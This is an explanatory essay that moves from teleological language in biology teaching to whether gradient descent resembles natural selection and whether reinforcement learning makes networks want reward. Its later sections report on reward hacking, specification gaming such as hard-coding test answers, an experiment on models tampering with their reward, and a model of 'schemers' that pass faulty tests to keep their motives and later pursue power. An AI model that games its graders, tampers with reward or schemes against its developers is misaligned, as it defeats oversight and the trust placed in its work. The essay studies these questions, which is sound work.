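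The argument for regulating teleological thinking instead of removing it is partly psychological, since even professional physical scientists fall back on purpose-based explanations when an experiment overloads their attention. *A possible progression hypothesis for metacognitive vigilance of intuitive teleological thinking* (Cupo, González Galli and Soto, 2025) also starts from the view that nobody can entirely eliminate this way of thinking.

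Thinking about purpose is also useful to biologists. Someone who asks what a grasshopper's colour seems designed for may guess that it hides the insect from predators, and can then test the guess. The philosopher Michael Ruse holds that biologists could not explain adaptations by selection without first thinking of them as if somebody had designed them. That seems too strong, because a biologist could start by noticing that birds eat more of the brown grasshoppers than the green ones, and never ask what green is for. But asking what a trait is for is still a good source of hypotheses, which is enough to make a total ban on the language of purpose unattractive.

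Hartelt and Martens's successful lesson on when intuitive ideas are appropriate gives this policy some experimental support. But their experiment can't show which policy works better, because it didn't include a group whose teachers simply avoided purpose language. González Galli and his colleagues admit that vigilance is an ambitious goal that takes long, hard work. They doubt that a typical high-school class could follow a full discussion of whether selection explanations are themselves teleological.

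### Do students take the wording literally?

If students understand "to survive" as shorthand, teachers have little reason to avoid it. Zohar and Ginossar (1998), in *Lifting the taboo regarding teleology and anthropomorphism in biology education*, tested this in two ways. (Anthropomorphism means describing non-human things as if they had human thoughts or feelings.)

The first study compared high-school students' acceptance of such wording with how they actually reasoned. Students who accepted a sentence that gave an organism a purpose or a wish didn't necessarily believe it literally. In the second study, biology students used a textbook full of teleological and anthropomorphic wording, but they did not go on to use more of that wording, or more explanations of that kind, themselves. The students' comments on their own learning suggested that the wording had helped them.

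The textbook study is more relevant to teachers because it examines what happens after students read purpose language. It is evidence against the idea that such language is always harmful. But students who already used many teleological explanations before reading the book might have had little room to use more, and the book could still have made those explanations harder to correct. Reports that the wording was helpful aren't strong evidence of understanding either, since an explanation like "the bacteria needed resistance" feels helpful because it is easy to accept.

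In later interviews by Trommler and colleagues, some students who preferred a teleological explanation thought it explained why the thing existed, while others thought it described what the thing was good for. So a teacher can't assume that a whole class will understand the shorthand correctly, even if many students do.

Age probably matters. *The effect of age and of learning on the ability to distinguish* reports that maturation contributed to developing causal reasoning among 168 high-school and university participants, who took a computer-based test of whether they reasoned teleologically, anthropomorphically or causally. The children who learned about pilosas were much younger, and few of them can have meant "needed" as shorthand.

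The language of purpose may mislead older students in chemistry, where teachers often say that an atom "wants" a full outer shell of electrons. According to Science-Education-Research's *Learners' anthropomorphic thinking*, learners often mean this literally, or repeat it so much that they stop noticing what it implies. They then come to accept the atom's wishes as an adequate scientific explanation. It is much more plausible that a whale has wishes than that an atom does, so students may pick up the habit at least as easily in biology. However, chemistry students may say that atoms want electrons because they don't know the physics, in which case the wording fills an existing gap in their knowledge.

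### What happened in one German classroom

Gresch filmed a teacher who neither avoided purpose language nor explained it. The class had 27 seventh-graders at an academically selective school in north-west Germany. Two cameras and five audio recorders recorded their evolution unit, which lasted eight 90-minute periods. Gresch chose this unit from ten recorded units because teleological explanations were common throughout it.

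For homework before the first recorded period, the students had drawn an imaginary fish that was perfectly adapted to its environment. A boy whom Gresch calls Nils presented a shark with metal blades in its fins to slice up its prey. The teacher praised the presentation warmly and asked what the drawings had to do with evolution. Nils replied that living things evolve so that they are well adapted. The task had required students to design an animal, and Nils reasonably concluded that evolution does something similar.

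Three periods later, the class discussed how whales evolved from land mammals. The teacher asked what reasons a mammal that was "very happy on land" might have had to look for another habitat. Nils suggested that weaker animals went into the water to find food and told their young to stay there. The teacher called this a fantastic idea and asked him to bring in genetic information. Nils added the term but kept the same explanation, saying that the animals' genetic information predisposed them to stay in the water because it was "actually not so bad".

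In the seventh period, the teacher asked students to prove or disprove the statement "Evolution has no goal!" They had already copied a list of evolutionary mechanisms, including variation and selection, from the board. A girl called Nadine argued that every generation has a goal, such as better camouflage. The teacher replied that evolution must then plan ahead and say to itself that it needs thicker skin for the cold. He may have meant this as a challenge, but Nadine answered, "Exactly". After more than 18 minutes of discussion, he told the class that evolution has no goal, but then said that natural selection "chooses".

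Gresch interviewed the teacher about two months after the unit ended. The teacher said that he would mark such statements wrong in a test but welcomed them in class, because they motivated students and gave them something to discuss. He believed that his students had learned to reason well in Darwinian terms, but the recordings show much less progress than he remembered.

These lessons are a good argument against tolerating purpose language without explaining it. They don't show that the language itself harmed the students' understanding, because the students had also designed animals, heard praise for wrong explanations, and received no rule for telling good uses of purpose from bad ones. Gresch had no test scores from before and after the unit, and he had picked the class because it was an extreme case.

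An earlier study by Gresch and Martens found a similar mixture of teleological and scientific explanations in some twelfth-grade classes. In other classes, teachers consistently rejected teleological answers, and their students discussed goals in evolution more critically. Supporters of avoidance would expect this difference, but so would supporters of regulation, since the stricter teachers were openly contrasting good explanations with bad ones. We also can't tell from the recordings whether these teachers' students would have explained a new case any better on their own.

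### A study that could settle more of it

This evidence may mean that wording matters a good deal for children who don't know how selection works, and much less for students who do. Someone who knows that resistant bacteria were already there can understand "to survive" correctly, but someone who doesn't may take the phrase as the whole explanation. That would explain why Zohar and Ginossar's textbook did no obvious harm, while Nils and Nadine kept building on their teacher's hints. But these students differed in age, teaching and much else, so the comparison is only suggestive.

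The pilosa books can't answer the question either, because there was no version of the story that used purpose language.

Cristine Legare, Jonathan Lane and Margaret Evans ran an experiment comparing stories told to children in the language of need, desire or selection (*Merrill-Palmer Quarterly*, volume 59, issue 2, 2013). Separating need from desire is useful because "the animals needed food" is at least true, while "the animals wanted to change" wrongly gives them an intention.

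Researchers could test whether understanding natural selection protects students from being misled by purpose language. They would first teach natural selection to a randomly chosen half of the students. All the students would then read about a new species in one of two versions, one with purpose language and one without. Both versions would need the same facts about variation, inheritance and survival, or the experiment would only show that fuller explanations teach more. The students would then explain in their own words how another species evolved, and say whether the helpful mutation would have been any less likely if the organisms hadn't needed it. If understanding natural selection protects students, purpose language should lower the scores of the untaught group much more than those of the taught group.

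This study needs a large sample because it has to compare the effects of wording on two groups. Suppose that purpose wording lowers untaught students' scores by 0.3 standard deviations and has no effect on taught students. The study would need about 1,400 students, about twice as many as Hartelt and Martens recruited, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between the groups. Including both eight-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds would help to separate the effect of knowledge from that of age, but would double the sample. A third version of the text that kept the purpose language and explained it would also test Trommler and Hammann's policy.

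Even with a clear result, teachers would still have to decide how much class time to spend. If a short explanation protected students as well as weeks of practice in vigilance, most teachers would reasonably choose the explanation, although the practice might help students more when they next watch a misleading documentary. A test on bacteria also would not address Werth and Allchin's worry about values. Researchers would also have to ask students whether something is good because it is natural, and see whether the wording of their biology lessons changes the answer.

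## Whether gradient descent is a form of selection

Students learn that natural selection turns a beetle population brown because brown beetles leave more young, and that no individual beetle changes colour. A student who applied this lesson to a neural network would misunderstand its training, because training changes the network itself.

Gradient descent ordinarily adjusts a single network, without competition between networks, reproduction, or the elimination of networks that perform badly. In Lewontin's terms, the network's improvement has a transformational explanation, which is the wrong kind of explanation for the evolution of species.

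The changes also arise differently. Luria and Delbrück's bacteria mutated whether or not a virus was coming, but a training program calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss. A need-based explanation of the beetles fails because no process connects needing a colour with getting it. The training program provides that kind of connection, so it is true that the parameters changed because that would lower the loss.

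So far, gradient descent looks more like the students' misconception than like natural selection. But the evolutionary biologist Frank (2025) argues in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that gradient descent and natural selection share the same mathematics. The philosopher Grimmer (2026) goes further in *Direct From Darwin* by deriving several training methods from a model of an evolving population.

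### One step of selection and one step of training

Suppose a population has three equally common variants, with trait values of −1, 0 and 1. Individuals with these values leave 1, 2 and 3 offspring respectively, and every offspring inherits its parent's value. The average trait value starts at 0. Of every six offspring, one has the value −1, two have 0 and three have 1, so the new average is 1/3.

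We can get the same answer without counting offspring by dividing the covariance of trait and fitness by the mean fitness. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is the mean of trait times fitness, (−1 + 0 + 3)/3 = 2/3, minus the product of the mean trait and the mean fitness, which is 0. The mean fitness is 2, so the answer is (2/3)/2 = 1/3.

Another method is to multiply the variance of the trait by the gradient (slope) of the logarithm of fitness. The variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. Fitness in this example is 2 plus the trait value, so the gradient of log fitness at the starting average is 1/2. Their product is again 1/3.

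Now suppose a network has a single parameter, θ, which starts at 0. Its loss is −log(2 + θ), so lowering the loss is the same as raising log fitness. The programmer sets the learning rate, which scales the size of each step, to 2/3. The training program multiplies this by the gradient of log fitness, 1/2, and moves θ to 1/3.

The network has taken exactly the same step as the population's average. The network's parameter changed and is now 1/3, whereas no organism has a trait value of 1/3. The variants in the population did not change, and the −1s only became relatively rarer.

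The match lasts for only one step if the learning rate stays the same:

| Steps or generations | Population average | Network's parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 1.11 |

Selection uses up variation. After one generation the variance falls from 2/3 to 5/9, so the population evolves more slowly, and the programmer would have to cut the learning rate to 5/9 for the network to match it. Without mutation, the population's average can never pass 1, the highest value any organism has, whereas the network passes 1 on its fourth step.

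The two formulas agree exactly here only because fitness rises in a straight line. If the variants left 1, 2 and 4 offspring, the average would rise by 0.43, but variance times the gradient of log fitness would give 0.46. The two answers get closer as the spread of variants narrows.

### The Price equation and Frank's law

The covariance formula is part of an equation that George Price published in 1970. It splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

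change in average = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a trait value, w is fitness divided by mean fitness, and Δz is the difference between a parent's value and its offspring's. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the part of the change due to some variants becoming more common. The other term, E(wΔz), is the average change in the variants themselves, weighted by fitness, and is zero in the worked example. If every beetle darkened by the same amount and had the same number of young, the covariance would be zero instead. The equation separates variational from transformational change.

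A population of one has no variation, so its covariance is always zero. If we apply the equation literally to a single network, the second term accounts for all of the change in every training step, which supports the view that gradient descent is not selection.

Frank avoids this result by interpreting the covariance more broadly. The general law in the paper is:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The change in the parameters, Δθ, depends on a force f, usually the slope of performance, which the metric M scales in each direction. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as momentum, and ξ is random noise. In a population, M is the covariance matrix of the traits, which measures how much organisms vary in each direction. In a single network, the training method determines M, which in plain gradient descent is just the learning rate. Frank argues that the mathematics is the same whether or not M comes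 from a population.

A population that doesn't vary in a trait can't evolve in that trait by selection, just as a network can't learn through a parameter whose learning rate is zero. The law also shows what different training methods have in common. Newton's method, for instance, uses the curvature of the loss to set how far to move in each direction, which is the role variation plays in a population.

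But Frank also calls the law "simply a notational partition of change". No training method could violate it, so fitting it is no evidence that a method works by selection. Price told a friend that his equation described tuning a radio as readily as biological evolution, according to a passage quoted in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012). Fernando and colleagues add that the equation is not an algorithm. In the worked example, it gives the first step, but calculating the second requires knowing how the variants are distributed after the first.

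### Random mutations can add up to a gradient

Two earlier papers connected gradient descent with processes that actually mutate a network and keep some of the results.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a program that makes a small random change to every parameter of one network. The program keeps any change that doesn't raise the loss. It often keeps a change that raises the loss slightly, but usually undoes one that raises it a lot. As the changes become very small, the network's path approaches gradient descent with added noise, and the average over many runs approaches plain gradient descent.

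A network with one parameter shows why. Suppose the loss rises by 1 for every unit increase in the parameter, and each mutation adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability. At one setting of the rule, the program keeps every mutation that decreases the parameter but only about 90 per cent of those that increase it. Counting rejected mutations as no change, the parameter then changes by an average of −0.0048 per mutation, close to the −0.005 predicted by the formula for very small mutations. The parameter moves down the slope on average even though helpful mutations are no more likely to occur than harmful ones.

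The program behind this result changes one network and accepts or rejects each change, so there is no population and nothing reproduces. Grimmer also objects that the acceptance rule comes from physics, where its main setting represents temperature. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training. To match this, Whitelam and colleagues' scheme would need the mutations to become smaller or the "temperature" to rise on a schedule, and there is no obvious biological reason for either.

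*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from a model in population genetics. The paper's program makes many randomly altered copies of a network, tests each one separately, and keeps the best as the parent of the next generation. If the loss surface is smooth, the best copy approaches the network that a gradient step would produce as the number of copies grows without limit and the changes become very small.

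The number of copies matters because random changes rarely point in the best direction. According to a formula from Kucharavy and colleagues, if a network has two parameters, one random direction in six lies within 30 degrees of the steepest one. With three parameters, about one in 15 does, and with a hundred, fewer than one in 10³¹ do. Large chatbots have billions of parameters. Kucharavy and colleagues point out that an evolutionary program doesn't need to match the gradient so closely to train a network, and they tested theirs on recognising handwritten digits. Still, a program that calculates the gradient immediately finds a direction that random mutation would almost never produce.

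### What Grimmer proves

Grimmer imagines a large population that reproduces asexually. Each organism's genotype is a list of numbers, like a network's parameters, and offspring inherit the list with small random errors that are not biased toward helpful changes. Fitness depends on the genotype and the environment, but not on how common other genotypes are. The environment may differ from one generation to the next, much as training uses a different batch of examples at each step.

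The proof follows a small cluster of similar organisms and their descendants. If the genotypes in the cluster follow a bell curve, and the cluster is narrow compared with the bends in the fitness landscape, the average genotype moves each generation by roughly the cluster's variance times the gradient of log fitness. This is the rule from the worked example. With the variance as the learning rate, it is also the rule for stochastic gradient descent, the standard form of gradient descent that uses one batch of examples at a time. The network therefore corresponds to the average of a cluster, not to an organism. The average can move while every organism keeps the genotype it was born with, so transformational and variational change no longer conflict.

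Mutation makes the cluster wider in every generation. Left alone, it would soon be too wide for the approximation to hold. Grimmer therefore divides the cluster into narrower ones, picks one at random, and follows only its descendants. The average of the chosen cluster usually differs a little from the old average, so each choice gives the path a random nudge. This is a form of drift. When the variation is the same in every direction, the noise has to obey a simple rule:

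variance of the noise = variance added by mutation − increase in the learning rate

Suppose mutation adds 0.01 to the variance in each generation. If the learning rate stays constant, the noise must have a variance of 0.01. If the learning rate falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the noise variance must rise to 0.03, because the averages of narrower clusters are more spread out. If the learning rate rises from 0.10 to 0.105, the noise variance must fall to 0.005. The learning rate can't rise from 0.10 to 0.12 in one generation, because the noise variance would have to be negative.

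Grimmer proves that stochastic gradient descent with this noise simulates an evolving lineage to a good approximation. The learning rate must also be small where the landscape curves sharply, and the programmer can't set it from the gradient at the network's current position.

Ordinary training doesn't include this noise. The examples in each batch vary by chance, but Grimmer treats that variation as part of the changing environment, not as drift. A training run also covers only one lineage. To reconstruct the whole population's history, a researcher would have to run many lineages and give more weight to those with higher accumulated fitness. The proof shows that biologists can use gradient methods to simulate evolution, which is Grimmer's main aim, but not that a developer who trains one chatbot is running an evolving population.

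Adam, a very widely used training method, doesn't fit even after the noise is added. It keeps a running average of past gradients, so it can continue to move the parameters in the same direction where the loss is flat. When a population has no differences in fitness, only drift can move its average.

Grimmer alters Adam so that past gradients only amplify selection that is already acting. These gradients stretch the cluster in the direction it has been moving, and the extra variation speeds up any further selection in that direction. On level ground, stretching the cluster does not move it. The altered version also sets each parameter's step size from earlier gradients only, whereas Adam includes the current one. Both versions climbed a narrow, curving ridge that programmers often use as a test. That is encouraging for the altered method, but the ridge has only two parameters, so the result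 is weak evidence of how well the method would train a large network.

### Average, mechanism and direction

People who call gradient descent "selection" may be making a claim about how an average moves, about the mechanism that moves it, or about whether useful changes are more likely to arise. The answers differ:

| Process | How does the average move? | What happens to individuals? | Are helpful changes more likely to arise? |
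|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection on beetles | Towards higher fitness, faster when there is more variation | None changes, but some leave more young | No |
| Randomly mutating one network and keeping some changes | Down the gradient of the loss, over many runs | One network changes whenever the program keeps a mutation | No |
| Gradient descent | Down the gradient of the loss on the current examples | One network changes at each step | Yes, because the program calculates them |

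The shared mathematics concerns the first column. Frank and Grimmer show that an average can change in the same way in very different processes, but those processes can produce that change by different means. The middle row is useful for teaching because it separates random change from the existence of a population, which occur together in biology.

Fernando and colleagues argue that researchers confuse two meanings of "selection". Price wanted a general sense in which selection occurs whenever the amounts of different things come to depend on some property they have, as when someone chooses the ripest apples from a box. Darwinian selection is narrower. It requires things that multiply and pass on their characteristics, sometimes with variation, a definition Fernando and colleagues take from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Fire doesn't meet this definition because, although it multiplies,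 it doesn't inherit anything that could accumulate into adaptations.

Fernando and colleagues discuss a theory of the brain in which a synapse, a junction between brain cells, becomes more likely to release its chemical signal if a reward followed the last release. Such synapses climb a gradient of reward. They count this as selection in Price's sense but not in Darwin's, because the synapses don't copy themselves.

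Gradient descent doesn't seem to be a form of selection either. Even if we call each updated network the only child of the previous one, no parent can leave more offspring than another when every parent has exactly one. By the same standard, the successive states of a kettle of warming water would also count as a line of descent. Avidians are different because they copy themselves and compete for space. A developer who trains ten networks and releases the best one is also selecting among them, although gradient descent made each one good.

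A lesson on beetles is most likely to mislead students about the direction of changes in gradient descent. Mutations don't arise because they are useful, whereas the training program calculates each gradient step to reduce the loss. The program still has no foresight. It finds the slope of the loss at the network's current parameters, on the current examples, and a change that helps with those examples may make the network worse at others.

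A network that training moves towards lower loss doesn't necessarily seek lower loss. In the worked example, the network was a single number, which can't want anything, yet it moved towards lower loss at every step. The training program calculated the direction of that movement. *Optimisation*, an online essay, points out that behaviour can achieve an outcome because predictions about the outcome guide it, or because a selective process favoured behaviour that achieved it. Often both are true to some degree. We therefore have to examine a trained network's behaviour or internal workings to learn whether it predicts and pursues anything.

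### A good network that training can't reach

People often use a selection argument to predict that training will produce a network with some property, such as a particular goal, because such a network would get a very low loss. Biologists would reject the same argument for dolphins evolving gills, because even if gills would serve dolphins well, evolution may not be able to reach them through small steps that are each useful.

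Gradient descent has a similar limitation. Suppose that a network has one parameter, which starts at 0. The loss falls to 0.5 when the parameter is 1, rises to 2 when it is 3, and falls to 0 when it is 5. Small steps downhill take the parameter to 1 and leave it there. The loss is lower at 5, but the parameter can't get there from 1 in small steps without the loss rising first. So whether gradient descent reaches a good network depends on the losses between the starting point and that network, as well as on how good the network is.

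Real networks get stuck less easily than this one, because a network with billions of parameters has many ways around an obstacle. Kucharavy and colleagues cite research suggesting that extra parameters smooth the landscape and connect its low points. This makes it more plausible that training will reach some network with a low loss. We can't tell from this which one it will reach, and networks with equally low loss may behave quite differently on examples that weren't in the training data.

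If a network has a low loss but slight changes to its parameters make it much worse, the random variation between batches may move it away from those parameters. Some researchers think that training therefore favours "flat" regions, where slight changes do little harm. Grimmer mentions a parallel in experiments with digital organisms, in which high mutation rates favoured organisms that could tolerate mutations over those with the highest peak fitness. The evidence on flatness in neural networks is mixed, and Kucharavy and colleagues think flatness has more to do with redundancy in how a network recognises features than with how well it handles new examples.

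A sound selection argument therefore has to explain why small steps from a typical starting point, on the examples the developers use, would lead to a network with the property, and why they wouldn't lead first to a different network that scores just as well.

### Evolution or a lifetime's learning?

Even people who accept the mathematical connection disagree about which part of a chatbot's history resembles evolution. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to human evolution, and compares human learning to a trained model picking up a new skill from examples in a prompt.

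The comparison fits several facts that are puzzling if training is like a child's education. Pretraining takes several orders of magnitude more text than any person will ever read. A person can learn a new skill from an explanation or a handful of examples, and so can a finished model if they are in its prompt. Networks may also lose one skill when developers train them on another, which rarely happens so suddenly to people. Buckman suggests that something similar happens in evolution, and one reader of the essay gave the example of our ancestors losing the ability to breathe underwater after they left the sea.

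Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* compares an ordinary training run with development within one lifetime, and evolution with an outer loop of many training runs. After each run, a program resets the network and adjusts its starting parameters or learning method to improve the next run. This outer loop seems closer to biological evolution than a single run does, because a genome helps to build a brain that can learn a language but doesn't store the words, whereas gradient descent acts directly on the parameters that produce a chatbot's words.

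Grimmer's own estimate, however, supports Buckman on the amount of data. A line of ancestors, from parent to child, hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have heard 730 billion words. The language model GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and later models have trained on trillions, so a single training run can involve as much language as that whole line heard.

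Buckman accepts that the analogy is imperfect. Large language models have more parameters than human DNA has letters, and at the start of a conversation they can already do far more than a newborn baby. The analogy may still help people form reasonable expectations about how much data a network needs and how quickly it can learn something new. But it compares only the scale and speed of the two processes, so it gives no reason to think networks compete or reproduce during training.

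## Whether training makes a network want reward

A training program can lower a network's loss or raise its reward without the network trying to do either, though the word "reward" makes the second case harder to see. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward. A reader could easily conclude that the trained network wants reward, but this conclusion resembles the need-based explanation of the brown beetles.

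### One training step

Suppose a network chooses between two actions, A and B. It outputs one number, called a logit, which a fixed formula converts into the probability of A. A logit of 0 gives A a probability of 0.5, and a higher logit gives a higher probability. The training program picks an action at random using these probabilities. It picks A, which earns a reward of 1.

A policy-gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning, then makes A more likely by this rule:

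change in logit = learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of A)

With a learning rate of 1, the logit rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and A's probability becomes about 0.62. If the program draws A again and gives the same reward, the probability rises to about 0.71. A first reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 0.73, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5. In a large network, the program carries the same calculation back through the layers and changes the parameters that produced the logit.

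The reward set the size of the change, but it was never an input to the network. After the first step, the programmer could delete the code that calculates rewards, and the network would still choose A 62 per cent of the time.

The rule also can't strengthen an action that the network never takes. Even if B would earn a reward of 100, that reward can't affect the network until the program draws B.

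### Two arguments that reward is not the goal

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that networks trained in this way will not usually make reward their main goal. Under Turner's demanding definition, a person whose main goal was reward would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, and would reliably make similar choices in other situations.

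Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, probably those for recognising rubbish, reaching for it and finding the bin. Suppose the robot later works out that pressing the button changes it. It would use the motives it already has to decide whether to press the button itself. Pressing it would put no rubbish in the bin, and would strengthen button-pressing, so the robot would collect less rubbish in future. A robot that cares about rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

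Training can favour networks that get a lot of reward without producing networks that want reward, because it also favours everything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only when rubbish goes in the bin, a robot that wants tidy rooms will do just as well as one that wants reward. Turner uses evolution to answer the usual argument that favouring networks that get a lot of reward should produce networks that want it. Evolution favoured animals that spread their genes, but it did not produce animals whose main goal is to spread them.

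The comparison with evolution refutes the inference, but it is less reliable for making predictions about chatbots. No early human had the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not strengthen thoughts about it.

Some mathematical results guarantee that a learning method will eventually find the behaviour with the highest reward, but Turner points out that they depend on conditions real training doesn't meet, such as trying every action in every situation. If these results applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world for cocaine, provided the drug was rewarding enough.

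Sam Ringer reached a similar conclusion by describing training from the network's point of view. Ringer imagines a conscious network that wakes with no memories, takes some actions and falls unconscious. It then wakes again, still with no memories, but slightly more inclined to do some things than before. It never encounters a reward. Ringer concludes that reward selects behaviour and does not motivate it. A network might still learn to deceive people, but only because training happened to strengthen deceptive behaviour or produced some goal that deception serves.

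### The agent that ran right

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded the network for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the network often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway.

Going to the coin and going right earned the same reward in training, so reward could not have favoured one over the other. The result also counts against the idea that this network wanted reward, since a network that wanted reward and understood where it came from would have gone to the coin.

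However, CoinRun doesn't show that Ringer's account is better than the everyday one, because a creature that wants a reward can be just as wrong about how to get it. A reader of Ringer's essay gave the example of a dog that gets a biscuit for putting its paw on the answer to a sum. If the answer is always six, the dog will learn to put its paw on the six, even if it wants the biscuit very much. Another reader thought CoinRun was merely a case of overfitting, meaning that the network had learned a pattern peculiar to its training examples. That describes the failure fairly well but leaves open what the network was pursuing.

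### Breeding dogs or rewarding one

People often compare reinforcement learning to teaching a dog to sit by giving it a biscuit when it does. The dog sits next time because it hopes for another. Ringer instead compares it to a trainer who asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from those that do, and kills the rest. After enough generations, the trainer has a dog that sits on command, even though none of the dogs was ever given a biscuit.

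Comparing training to dog breeding correctly implies that nobody offers the network anything, but it also implies competitors and offspring, which gradient descent lacks. A breeder can also succeed without knowing anything about dogs' brains, whereas a training program calculates each change to the network. One of Ringer's readers instead compared training to a surgeon who watches a dog's brain while the dog tries to sit, adjusts the brain, wipes the dog's memory and asks it to sit again.

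Rewarding one dog is a better comparison than Ringer allows. The dog eats the biscuit, but its behaviour changes because signals alter its brain, much as a training step alters a network's parameters. Dogs also keep sitting on command after the biscuits stop, so their training can't work only by making them expect food. The important difference is that a dog remembers earlier biscuits, while a network usually starts each attempt with no record of earlier attempts, even though they have changed its parameters.

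A memory of past rewards is not the only way to know about reward, however. A chatbot has read about it.

### A network that already knows about reward

Pretraining data includes a lot of text about reinforcement learning, graders and reward. Suppose a chatbot is learning to write code, and in a few attempts it writes, before answering, that the grader will probably run only the visible tests. If those attempts get more reward, the policy-gradient step makes all the words in them more likely, including the remark about the grader. Over many steps the chatbot may come to think about the grader habitually, and then to choose its answers accordingly, even though the training program never shows it a reward.

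A network can learn to pursue reward if the programmer shows it the rewards. Suppose one of two levers pays out. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and if the payout then moves to the right lever, it keeps pulling the left one until further training changes it. Suppose the same training method is used on a network that receives its reward history as input, and the programmer often moves the payout during training. Once trained, this network switches levers after, say, five failures, even with its parameters frozen. So a training method that contains no plan for finding reward can produce a network that pursues it.

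The second network is an easy case, because reward is one of its inputs. A chatbot that runs tests on its own code and reads the results is somewhat similar, except that a test result is only evidence about reward.

We therefore can't deduce from a network's training method that it wants reward, because the same method can produce networks that want reward and networks that don't. The claim may still be true of a particular network.

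### What Turner conceded

Turner returned to the subject after chatbots repeatedly cheated on programming tasks, which many people took as proof that he was wrong. He replied that the phrase "reward hacking" covers two things. In specification gaming, a network finds a way to score well that the designers didn't intend, such as writing out the expected answers to a test instead of a working program. In reward-seeking, the network acts in order to raise the reward itself. Turner's 2022 argument was about reward-seeking, and he thinks nearly everything people have observed since is specification gaming.

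Turner also withdrew part of that argument. He had assumed that a network couldn't make reward its main goal unless it thought about reward early in reinforcement learning, and that it would know nothing about reward at that stage. Pretrained models already know about reward by then. Partly for that reason, he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He also thinks a model may have read that clever AIs always pursue reward, and may act out that stereotype.

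Turner's best evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead a Claude model by stages towards editing its reward function. It did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model rarely tampered with its reward, but a network could choose every answer for the sake of reward without ever touching the code that calculates it. Turner accepts that researchers have no reliable test for whether a network does this. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, or treating reward as a means to something else.

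Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a network that mainly pursues reward. He would concede that he was wrong if a published result showed a network that, when it could not have both, chose more reward over finishing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks. The network would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, without anyone having instructed or deliberately trained it to behave this way. Refuting a stricter version of the prediction would also require evidence that the behaviour did not come from training on text about badly behaved AIs.

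These conditions are commendably specific, but the one about influencing the signal makes them hard to meet. A network could always do what it expected the grader to like, purely for the reward, without refuting Turner's prediction.

### Why different motives can score equally well

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris in December 2025, proposes a way to reason about all these possibilities together. It treats a network's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the network does. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. A motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions the network believes will lead to some outcome. A motive in this sense need not involve feelings, and the outcome can be as small as closing every bracket in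 a piece of code.

To predict which motives training will favour, they draw a causal diagram. In their example, a coding network's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. Reward determines which patterns gain influence in training and therefore guide the network once people use it. Training favours a motive if pursuing it also brings about reward. A network that wanted a high number in the training log could edit the log, but this would not lead training to strengthen the motive. If the network can't edit the log, it can raise the number only by passing more tests, and training then strengthens this motive as much as any other that leads to the same reward.

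Suppose there are ten tests and one of them is wrong, so that only a faulty program can pass it. A network that wants to write correct code passes nine. Networks with several other motives pass all ten:

| What the network wants | Tests passed | Why it passes the wrong test |
|---|---|---|
| To do what the developers intended | 9 | It doesn't |
| Reward | 10 | The test brings reward |
| Influence over how the model behaves in use | 10 | A high score keeps its motives in place |
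| Something long-term, such as power | 10 | It has to reach users before it can pursue this |
| Several narrow things, including passing tests | 10 | Passing tests is one of them |

The four networks that pass every test behave the same way and get the same reward, so the reward does not favour any of them over the others. Mallen and Shlegeris call networks that want reward, or something causally close to it, "fitness-seekers". Those that want a later consequence of gaining influence are "schemers", and those with a patchwork of narrow motives are "kludges".

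Something other than the score must then determine which motive develops. Many different long-term goals can motivate good performance, so there are more ways to be a schemer than to want reward. But a network that wants reward directly doesn't have to work out why reward would help it later, and training may favour the shorter reasoning. A patchwork of habits is faster still but helps less on unfamiliar tasks. The outcome also depends heavily on what the network learned in pretraining.

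Flawed scoring is dangerous because it can penalize the motive the developers intended. With the wrong test, that motive is the only one in the table that loses marks. Developers can correct the test. They can also tell the network during training that they want it to pass every test, so that following instructions earns full marks too.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to find the best-scoring motives every time. Many current AI models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some cheats that would have earned reward, just as the program in the two-action example might never draw B. Training can also be unable to produce a motive that would score well. Their model also leaves out a network's reflection on its own goals, which Mallen later said might matter most.

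### Wanting something close to reward

In 2026 Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argued that people who worry about networks seeking reward should worry equally about networks seeking other things close to reward in the chain of causes. Reward is a plausible goal because it is simple and applies to every task, but these other goals are plausible too.

One neighbour comes from the mathematics. In an episode with several actions, basic policy-gradient training strengthens each action in proportion to its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

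return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

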